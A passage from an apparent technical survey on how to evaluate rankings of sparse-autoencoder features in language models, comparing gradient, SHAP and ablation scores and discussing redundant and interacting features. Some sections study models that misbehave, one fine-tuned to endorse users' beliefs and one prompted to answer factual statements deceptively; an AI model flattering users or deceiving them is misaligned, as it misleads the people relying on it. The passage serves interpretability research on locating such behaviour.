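Shu and colleagues tested gradient times activation, under the name GradSAE, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The passages average about 124 words and the answers about three. The model was Gemma 2 9B Instruct, with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,000 features at layer 9. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For each question, they averaged each feature's score over the tokens, set the top features to zero at every token and let the model answer again. They then did the same with the features that had the highest average activation:

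| Features removed | Still correct, top by activation | Still correct, top by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the one feature ranked highest by gradient did more damage than removing the 20 most active features. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain this, because removing strongly active features should change the model's vectors more.

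The gap was larger in later layers. With the largest sets, accuracy fell to 9.1% for gradients and 73.8% for activation at layer 20, and to 6.5% and 69.5% at layer 31. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing ten features left 58.1% of answers correct for gradients and 80.0% for activation.

This is good evidence that gradient times activation finds influential features and that activation strength often misses them. It is weaker evidence about the order of the ranking, because one decisive feature and nine irrelevant ones could lower accuracy as much as ten that matter equally, and reversing the order of the ten would not change the result. Accuracy also changes only when the model writes a different answer, so the test misses any feature that lowers the answer's probability without changing the text. Activation strength is also a weak baseline. Comparing the features chosen by gradient times activation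 with those that have the largest measured effects would show how much the method could improve.

Shu and colleagues also tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage by replacing the top ten features for the original question with the top ten for the other. The model then gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases with gradients and 4.6% with activation, so features whose removal breaks an answer are rarely enough to produce one.

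### Finding features behind a recurring behavior

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared gradients with activations on the different task of finding what makes a model misbehave across many prompts. One list had the 100 features whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers to the same prompts. They used 35 pairs of answers for the model trained on inaccurate health information and 148 for the one that endorsed users' beliefs. The other list had the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

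They checked both lists by steering, turning each feature down in the misbehaving model and up in the well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behavior, and its features had a larger average effect. The outrage feature, which ranked first by attribution in both cases, also had the strongest effect of any feature on either list. Turning it up raised the rate of broad misbehavior by 53% and the rate of unwanted endorsement by 40%.

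The lists differ in their formulas and also in what they compare, since one compares two answers from a single model and the other compares two models. Some of the advantage might therefore come from using matched pairs of answers. Computing an activation difference on the same pairs would have separated the effect of the pairs from the effect of the formula.

Averaging over prompts can also rank features differently from how they would rank for a single output. Suppose feature A adds 1.4 to the log-probability of one bad answer and nothing to the other 34, while feature B adds 0.1 to all 35. A's average is 0.04 and B's is 0.10, so B ranks higher, even though A contributed 14 times as much to that one answer. This order is right for fixing the general behavior but wrong for explaining that answer. Subtracting the good answers has a similar effect, because a feature that the good and bad answers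 depended on equally gets a score of zero.

Steering tests the original output less directly, because it changes newly written answers, sometimes in another model. It can pass features that were inactive in the original answer, and it could fail a feature that did cause the answer, for instance if the feature's effect had already leveled off and turning it up further did nothing. The result therefore supports using gradients to find features to investigate, but provides little evidence about how those features should be ranked for any single answer.

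### Explaining a probe and changing the language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report the least favorable results for gradients in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used movie-review sentences from the SST-2 sentiment dataset, with GPT-2 Small and a 32,768-feature SAE at layer 7. They trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe on the SAE activations at each review's last token to predict whether the review was positive. The linear probe was right 76.1% of the time and the neural network 73.5%.

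They then explained the probes' predictions with three methods. Two were integrated gradients and gradient times input, where "input" means a feature's activation minus its average. The third was SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by giving each one its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add them. For a linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula,

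$$\phi_j(\mathbf{x}) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's coefficient, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 training sentences. Only the network can therefore show whether the methods agree. Its rank correlations, ignoring signs, were 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input.

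For the measured effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered or ablated each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful" after the review. They tested 116 features that had a non-zero coefficient in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects when they steered at the last token only:

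| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe coefficient | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods weakly predicted the size of effects but not their direction. After correction for multiple tests, four of these results remained significant: both linear results above 0.2, and the size correlations for SHAP and integrated gradients on the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed also drew 20 features at random ten times. The average correlations were similar, but none of the 150 individual tests was significant after correction, which is unsurprising with only 20 features in each.

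They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that the methods find causally important features. That seems clearly right, because all three methods start from the same probe, so they can agree about the probe and still be wrong about GPT-2.

#### Scores for one sentence and scores averaged over many

Xie and Al-Moubayed next compared SHAP scores for a single sentence with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they pooled the top 20 features from each ranking, ablated them and computed the correlations within the sentence:

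| Probe and candidates | Size, one sentence | Size, averaged | Signed, one sentence | Signed, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network, all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Network, active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all candidate features, the single-sentence scores predict the size of ablation effects far better than the averaged scores do, but mostly because they identify which features are active, which can be read off the SAE without an attribution method. Many features with high averaged scores are inactive in any given sentence, so ablating them does nothing. Among active features, the single-sentence scores have no advantage for the linear probe and do worse than the averaged scores for the network.

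Among active features, the single-sentence scores still predict direction better than the averaged scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that averaging destroys information about direction. However, the single-sentence scores barely predict direction, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09, and most of the gap comes from the averaged scores' negative correlations.

Those negative values are probably an artifact of the formula. For the linear probe, the averaged score is $w_j$ times the difference between a feature's average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its average in the 100 training sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise. For a feature whose activation has a standard deviation of 1, it would typically be about ±0.1. The sign of the averaged score is therefore nearly random, and it is set once for all the test sentences.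 SHAP scores for the network should cancel in the average for much the same reason.

So this comparison is poor evidence against averaging in general. Averaging $w_j x_j$ without subtracting $\mu_j$ would have kept the sign of the coefficient.

#### How much of the mismatch comes from the probe

The scores explain what a probe predicts, but the interventions change what GPT-2 writes. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured effects on GPT-2's output, to test whether features matter to the language model itself. But the probe may rely on patterns that GPT-2 doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", so a score could describe the probe perfectly and still not match the measured effect.

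The linear probe's coefficients had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects, but the attribution scores computed from them had a correlation of −0.05. This drop must come from multiplying the coefficients by $x_j - \mu_j$ and averaging, since the coefficients and the scores describe the same probe. The difference between the probe and GPT-2 therefore can't be the whole explanation for the scores' low correlation.

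Even without averaging, subtracting the mean can give a score the wrong sign. For example, a feature with a coefficient of −1, an activation of 0.2 and an average activation of 0.5 has a score of −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.3. Xie and Al-Moubayed count a positive score as correct if turning the feature up raises the output. But turning this feature up would lower the output, even if GPT-2 behaved exactly like the probe. The same mismatch occurs for every inactive feature with a positive average, and about 87% of the SAE activations in this study were zero.

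Another mismatch is that the scores describe the last token, while the ablations and some of the steering changed every token. Restricting the steering to the last token raised the size correlation for integrated gradients on the network from 0.15 to 0.28.

A value of 0.41 is still far from a good prediction, and the choice of a probe probably explains much of the remaining error. Guo and colleagues used gradients of the model's own output and correctly predicted the sign of a single ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Measuring how much of the error comes from the probe would require scoring the same 116 features by the gradient of GPT-2's own "wonderful" minus "awful" logit, times the change the intervention makes.

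#### Inserted and deleted sentiment

To test the methods against known causes, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 sentence pairs by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word, and another 100 by appending a clause such as "it was wonderful." to a neutral sentence. They checked whether each score ranked features whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

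SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted words but only 0.520 for deleted words. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the deletions did affect the model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Word position may be a simpler explanation, because they read the activations at the last token, and the inserted word always comes right before the end, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Averaged SHAP scores also reached 0.792 on insertions, the same as the single-sentence scores, so a method may do well on this test mostly by picking features that are important in general.

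A ranking of active features can't include a feature that became inactive when a word was deleted from the prompt. Explaining the effect of missing text requires comparing the prompt with a version that contains it, as patching does.

### Features a probe reads and features the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with the language model more directly. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". They then took a linear probe that distinguishes true from false statements at layer 20. They ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary first by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and then by the absolute gradient of the "True" minus "False" logit, averaged over the dataset.

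The rankings had little in common, with only 22 shared features in their top 200. Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of 16 features, keeping the SAE's error term, and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
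| Steepest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

For comparison, removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%. The first set came from a procedure that learned which few features were enough to reproduce the probe's output on these prompts.

The poor result for gradients is little evidence about gradient *times activation*, which Tiwari and colleagues did not test. Their gradient ranking was almost unrelated to average activation (a correlation of 0.07), so its top 16 features may well have included several that were rarely active. Ranking by alignment with the probe has the same problem. Including activation in that ranking nearly tripled the share of flipped answers, and it might have helped the gradient ranking just as much.

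Tiwari and colleagues attribute the shared set's success to its features being both active and aligned with the probe. But neither ranking accounts for activation, so a feature can rank high in both without being active. Features that rank high in both may be more likely to matter for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

Counting flips can also hide large effects. Ranking by absolute gradient can place a feature that pushes toward "True" beside one that pushes equally hard toward "False", and removing both may leave the answer unchanged. Something like this happened with the shared features, where removing 96 flipped 31% of answers but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the other way. The amount removed from the model's vectors made little difference to the number of flips. The set most aligned with the probe removed 13.9% of their length and the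 shared set only 5.7%, yet the shared set flipped twice as many answers.

### Whether each input needs its own ranking

If a feature had about the same effect wherever it was active, one could measure that effect once and reuse the result. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether features behave this way in three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, zeroes a feature on up to 64 prompts where it is active and records, for each prompt, the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary as a vector. If the feature has the same effect each time, these vectors should point in about the same direction.

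Hoang and colleagues found that very few features had effects with one consistent direction. Among features involved in naming a city's country, 10,632 had enough data, and only 25 of those had such effects. Among 239 features active on tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, three did. The exact counts depend on the thresholds, and the method could not assign any clear pattern to many of the features. Between 14% and 36% of the country features with enough data, depending on the dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions.

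Features can be important even if their effects are inconsistent. In one dictionary, zeroing nine features at the final token cut accuracy on a word-lookup task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing random sets of features with similar activations left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues show that one can't assume a feature promotes the same tokens on every input. This doesn't establish that the feature's rank changes, because the direction of an effect can vary while the size used to rank it stays constant. Suppose a copying feature adds 2 to the logit of "apple" when the answer is "apple", and 2 to the logit of "car" when the answer is "car". The two effects point in different directions, but the feature contributes 2 to the correct answer both times.

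Shu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on rank. They compared the top half of the ranking (about 51 features) between different questions on the same passage. The lists overlapped by 90% when features were ranked by activation, because most of the text was identical, but by only 50% when they were ranked by gradient times activation. Noise in the gradient-based score may explain some of this difference, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because removing the features that ranked highest by that score did far more damage than removing the most active ones.

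Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example in which the important feature changes with the prompt. They asked a model for the color of grass and found two features about green, both active on the same token and with similar descriptions. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. (These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features write to several later layers.)

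In a preliminary test, Goel and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one in each group that mattered on a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Also showing it the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381. The test was small, but the result fits the idea that a feature's general description is a poor guide to its role in one answer.

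These results, along with Noël's finding that a feature's effect varies greatly from token to token, strongly support computing a new ranking for each input. The main contrary evidence is Xie and Al-Moubayed's network probe, where averaged scores predicted the size of effects better (0.37 against 0.08), but problems with that experiment make it hard to rely on. Averages may still be useful for deciding which features to check first, or for studying a behavior that recurs across prompts.

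### Why the results for gradients differ

The experiments with gradients differ in three ways that affect how well a score can do:

| Study | What the gradient score explains | Measured effect | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | The model's answer to one question | Correct answers lost when a set is removed | Features with a positive score on the prompt |
| Guo and colleagues | The correct answer's log-probability | Change in that log-probability when one feature is removed | Features that predict the answer |
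| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Bad answers minus good ones, averaged | Behavior of new answers under steering | About two million features |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | A probe's sentiment prediction | GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" | 116 features used by the probe |
| Tiwari and colleagues | The "True" minus "False" logit, averaged and without activation | Answers flipped when a set is removed | 16,384 features |

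The choice of target seems to matter most. In all three studies that multiplied the gradient of the model's own output by activation, the score predicted well how removing features would change that output, although the correlations that Guo and colleagues measured in the Gemma models were only about 0.6. The two poor results among the five experiments came from a score that explained a probe and from one that left out activation.

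The choice of which features to rank also affects how hard the test is. Most active features have little effect on any one answer. In the main experiment by Shu and colleagues, removing the features with the lowest scores under either method reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. A ranking of all active features can therefore do well just by separating the few that matter from the rest. Xie and Al-Moubayed had already discarded rarely active features and those the linear probe didn't use, so they were ranking features that were more alike. This probably lowered their correlations, but it can't be the main cause of the failure, because Guo and colleagues also started from a preselected list and still got a correlation of 0.94 with measured effects in GPT-2.

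A score that matches ablation perfectly can still give a bad explanation, because both can pick the same artifacts of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan repeated their comparison of training runs using gradient scores. In GPT-2, 12.5% of the top 50 features by gradient times activation and 7.0% of those by integrated gradients had a match in another run, compared with 5.5% for zero ablation. Subtracting the first principal component before training raised the two gradient figures to 83.5% and 82.0%. Gradient scores therefore shared most of ablation's problem with massive activations, and the same correction helped.

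## When features duplicate, oppose or depend on one another

Every score so far describes one feature at a time. Removing a feature shows what it adds when all the others are present, but the effects of features don't always add up. Two features may do the same job, so that removing either one alone changes little. They may work only as a pair, or one may cancel part of the other's effect. A list of single effects can therefore mislead readers about what produced the output, even if each effect is measured perfectly.

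### Two features, combined in different ways

Suppose two features both have activation 1 and the output is the larger of the two activations. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A ranking based on ablating one feature at a time would therefore put both at the bottom, next to features that do nothing.

Now suppose, as in an earlier example, that the output is the product of the two activations. Removing either feature costs 1, and removing both still costs only 1. Anyone who added up the single effects would expect a fall of 2. The table also includes the average of the two activations, where single effects do add up:

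| | Larger of the two | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall without one feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall without both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one feature | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these OR, AND and ADDER gates. The OR case is an old puzzle about causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks through an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

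Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown such exact duplicates in a large language model, and expected most shared causes to add up at least partly. A milder form of duplication seems more likely. In the earlier example of a curve that levels off, two features each add 3 to its input. Removing one lowers the output by 0.047, while removing both lowers it by 0.998.

Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates among the connections between components of GPT-2 small, using the prompts with two names. They searched once by removing connections from a normal run and once by restoring connections in a run on an altered prompt. The removal search misses OR gates because the duplicate connection still works, while the restoration search misses AND gates because the partner connection is still missing. They therefore labeled a connection OR if they found it only by restoration, AND if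 they found it only by removal, and ADDER if they found it both ways.

They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little. The results for one connection partly follow from how they sorted the connections, but those for two are a real test. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of duplicates. These experiments did not involve SAE features, so they only suggest what to look for among such features.

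### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the quantity that SHAP estimates in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments: a feature's contribution averaged over all orders of adding the features. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in set $S$ are present, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the value of feature $i$ among $N$ features as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

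Two features can be added in only two orders, each with weight ½. In the OR case, a feature adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its value is 0.5. In the AND case, it adds 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its value is again 0.5.

The Shapley value is 0.5 in all three columns of the table because Shapley values must sum to the total effect and interchangeable features must get equal values. The Shapley value corrects the zero that ablation gives to duplicates, but it doesn't show whether removing one feature would eliminate none, half or all of the effect. SHAP has the same limitation.

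The interaction between the two features tells the cases apart:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two features is negative if they are duplicates, positive if they need each other and zero if their effects are additive. Measuring it takes four runs per pair. An exact Shapley value for 100 features would need $2^{100}$ runs, about $10^{30}$, so in practice one has to estimate it from a sample of subsets.

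### Necessity and sufficiency

It's often clearer to ask separately whether a set of features is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A set is *necessary* to the extent that removing it destroys the output, and *sufficient* to the extent that keeping only that set preserves the output. In the OR case, each feature is sufficient but not necessary, and in the AND case, each is necessary but not sufficient.

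A test that keeps only the chosen set of features still leaves other things in place, such as the prompt, the error term and features at other layers, so a claim of sufficiency has to specify what the test removed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) make the same point about facts in a prompt in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They asked eight models to choose a financial advisor for a client and to name the three client details that mattered most. They then changed each detail alone and, in a separate test, kept that detail while masking the client's others. The rankings of details from the two tests correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

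The smallest set of features that preserves the output when kept can also differ from the smallest set that eliminates it when removed. Suppose features A, B, C and D each have activation 1, and the output is the product of A and B plus the larger of C and D, for a total of 2. Keeping only A, B and C preserves the whole output, but removing those three leaves 1 because D remains. Reducing the output to zero requires removing C, D and either A or B. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a minimal sufficient set needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, and a minimal necessary set needs the reverse.

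#### Deletion and insertion curves

One can test a whole ranking this way by removing features one at a time from the top and plotting the output after each step. A good ranking makes this deletion curve fall early. The accuracy figures from Shu and colleagues, with 1, 10, 20 and more features removed, are points on such a curve. For an insertion curve, one first removes all the ranked features and then restores them from the top, and a good ranking makes the curve rise early. The area under each curve summarizes the ranking in one number.

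The shapes of the deletion and insertion curves also depend on how the features combine. In the OR case, the deletion curve runs 1, 1, 0 and the insertion curve runs 0, 1, 1, so the ranking looks poor by deletion and excellent by insertion. In the AND case, the curves run 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, so the ranking looks excellent by deletion and poor by insertion. Yet both rankings are as good as possible, since the features are interchangeable. The areas under these curves are therefore useful for comparing rankings of the same output, but much less useful for comparing one output with another.

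*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that inserting features from the top of the ranking is equivalent to deleting them from the bottom if both use the same replacement values, because both curves then score the same sets of features. Deleting from the top scores the features that remain after the highest-ranked ones are removed, so it's worth plotting that curve as well as the insertion curve.

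They also state that a single ranking can be best at every length only if the best set of each size contains the best set one feature smaller. Features that need each other break this condition. Suppose the output is twice the product of A and B, plus C. The best single feature is C, which gives 1, but the best pair is A and B, which gives 2. Adding features in the order C, A, B gives outputs of 1, 1 and 3, while the order A, B, C gives 0, 2 and 3. Both orders have the same area, and neither is best at every length.

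### Features that oppose each other

Suppose feature C adds 3 to the output. Feature D, in a later layer, is active only because C is, and subtracts 2, leaving an output of 1. Removing C lowers the output by only 1, because D becomes inactive too. Removing D raises it by 2. D therefore ranks above C by absolute effect, although it would do nothing without C. Removing C while holding D at its original activation lowers the output by 3, which is C's direct contribution.

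Researchers have often called such behavior self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed attention layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B and found that, for layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components were already counteracting the earlier one in the intact model, and that removing it only takes away what they were responding to, rather than switching on a backup as the result might suggest.

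Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions changed. For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and a straight line predicted the intermediate steps fairly well. A backup that switches on should instead do nothing until some threshold. Among these 68 directions, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it.

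The ratio of 52 to 16 probably doesn't generalize, because the experiment used directions chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, and these were directions in the models' weights, not SAE features. But the experiment is a good reason to keep negative effects in a ranking, and to distrust a small effect for a feature that downstream features strongly counteract.

### How well single effects add up

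The most direct evidence on SAE features comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active features at one layer and token. They drew 384 random subsets, keeping each feature with a 50% chance, and subtracted the contributions of the features left out. They kept the rest of the vector fixed, including the error term. They ran the rest of the model and recorded an output score, usually the difference between two logits.

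They fit a model on 256 of the subsets. The model gives each feature one number and predicts a subset's score by adding up the numbers of the features present. They compared its predictions with the measured scores on the other 128 subsets. They did this for Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, including copying, factual recall and the prompts with two names.

The sums matched the measured scores well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised it to 0.996. In the typical prompt, the sums left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and task, while a pure OR or AND gate with two features would leave 33%. The sums also worked better for SAE features than for random directions spanning the same space in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verbs and their subjects in Mistral, they left 2.2%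 unexplained with SAE features and 12.0% with random directions.

These results don't show that one can add up ordinary ablation effects. The fitted number for a feature is its average effect when the others are randomly present or absent, whereas ablation measures its effect when all the others are present. In the OR case, each feature has a fitted number of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0. So sums of the fitted numbers could predict subsets well even where single ablations miss a pair of duplicates.

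The main results also come from fairly late layers, where little computation remains. At the earliest layers tested in the three models, the sums left 11% to 28% of the variance unexplained on copying, factual recall and the name prompts. Because all 16 features shared a layer and a token, the experiment can't detect duplicates at other positions or in other layers. Choosing features by activation may have left out some that mattered more.

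Effects added up much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features, from different layers of Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the features' individual effects had a rank correlation of 0.587 with measured accuracy, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.779. The correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law, where the pair terms probably fitted noise.

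*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports more overlap. In all 20 pairs of SAE features from the same biological pathway, removing both features had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This isn't surprising, since the pairs were chosen because they are related, and an evaluator should look for duplicates among related pairs.

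*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a result that is only weak evidence of redundancy in GPT-2. Removing any one of ten features tied to particular names lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average, yet removing fifteen such features together left 98% of answers correct. Duplicate features could explain this, but each feature mattered only on prompts about its own name, so most of the fifteen were probably irrelevant on any one prompt. The answer may also have stayed correct just because its lead was larger than 0.67.

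### Graphs that hold the active features fixed

An attribution graph describes how features depend on one another across layers. Its edges are gradients that estimate how much each active feature changes those in the next layer. The usual graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. This assumption failed in 74% to 89% of cases in Li's ablations on public TopK pairs, described earlier.

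TopK SAEs create dependencies between features that the language model itself does not have. Only $k$ features can be active at once, so when one rises above the cutoff, another must drop out. The features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations, so a graph that holds the set of active features fixed poorly predicts which features an ablation would activate.

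The graph is more reliable for small changes. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19% to 25% of cases, and the graph's median error was at most 2% of the true change.

Holding the selection fixed still predicted the output better than Li's correction, which predicts a new selection. On the verb task, the mean error was 0.146 logits with the selection fixed and 0.285 with the correction. The correction did worse than predicting no change, which had a mean error of 0.237.

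Fixed selections also make two dictionaries look more different than they are. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of features from another training run and compared the two SAEs' graphs. The match was 0.85 out of 1 when the second graph included inactive features, but 0.47 when it included only active ones. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff.

Even if every edge in the graph is correct, a path from a feature to the output doesn't prove that the feature caused the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Finding out whether an early feature mattered to the answer requires removing it and measuring how the answer changes. For predicting which features change in the next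 layer, Li found that exact recomputation was also faster than the corrected graph, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 ablations compared with 10.3.

### Splitting and absorption

Some duplicates come from the dictionary. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no general feature for punctuation. If the narrow features never overlap, as in the formal definition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), only one is active at a given token, so there is no duplicate.

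Duplicate features cause problems when several are active together. *C²R* (2026) describes this kind of splitting, in which one concept's activation is spread over redundant features. Suppose a concept adds 0.9 to the output score through three features that contribute 0.3 each. All three rank below an unrelated feature that contributes 0.5, although the concept as a whole matters more. If the output levels off once some of the three are active, each may seem to have no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed a behavior known to be tied to it, and suggests this kind of overlap as a reason.

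In *feature absorption*, a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature has taken them over. In the example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has a separate feature. If $\mathbf{w}_1$ stands for "female name" and $\mathbf{w}_2$ for what is specific to "Lily", an SAE can represent "Lily" with two active features, one for each direction, or with a single feature that points along $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$. The reconstruction is identical, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

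On a prompt about Lily, the general feature is inactive, so ablating it has no effect, even if the model relied on Lily's gender to write "she". The effect is attributed to the "Lily" feature instead, and a reader who knows it only as a feature for one name would miss why it mattered. A set of gender features chosen from prompts about Mary would also fail on this prompt.

Before claiming that a concept didn't matter, one should therefore simultaneously remove all the active features that might carry it. Features with similar decoder directions or descriptions are reasonable candidates. Li took a related precaution when comparing dictionaries for image models by allowing a weighted sum of several features to stand in for one.

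### Claims that need a ranking and claims that need a tested set

A ranked list is enough for claims about single features, such as which one would change the answer most if removed alone. It's also a good way to decide what to inspect first. Claims about several features together need a test of the set:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Removing this feature changes the answer more than removing that one | A ranking by single ablation effects |
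| An auditor should inspect these features first | A ranking, which can use gradient estimates |
| The answer doesn't depend on this concept | Joint removal of every feature likely to carry it |
| The answer depends on this set | Joint removal, compared with other sets of the same size |
| This set is enough to produce the answer | A run that keeps only this set, with a list of what else stayed in |
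| These two features are duplicates, or need each other | All four combinations of the pair |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested joint removal in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They collected the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning, then removed them all at once and measured the drop in the answer's probability. Removing random sets of the same size, including sets matched for the size of the edit, had effects close to zero. Removing an equal number of extra features along with the original set added almost nothing to the drop, which they take as a sign that the set was complete.

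That last check is weaker if the probability had already fallen near zero, because it couldn't fall much further. Removing the same number of the most strongly active features also did slightly more damage than removing the shared set, so being shared may not be what made those features important. A log-probability or logit difference would avoid this limit, and a run that kept only the shared set would test whether that set was sufficient.

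A ranking can supply the candidates for such a set, but one pass may not find them all. Mueller suggests removing the components already found and checking whether others then have an effect, which reveals backups that matter only once the main feature is gone. This won't find exact duplicates, because removing either one alone has no effect. To find those, one can remove similar features in groups, or start with all candidates removed and restore them one at a time.

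## Deciding which features count as relevant

To show that one ranking of features is better than another, an evaluator has to know which features should rank high. Evaluating search engines poses the same problem, and information retrieval researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing documents at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England.

The Cranfield method relies on a *test collection*, which is a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and relevance judgments that record how relevant each document is to each query. People called assessors make the judgments once, and researchers can then use them to score any number of search engines. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees describes such laboratory tests as cheaper and more diagnostic than tests with users, but also as an abstraction, because they reduce relevance to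 a match in topic. Many of the best-known collections come from TREC, a series of evaluation workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Nobody seems to have published a test collection for feature rankings, so the mapping and grading rules below adapt methods from retrieval and are not established practice.

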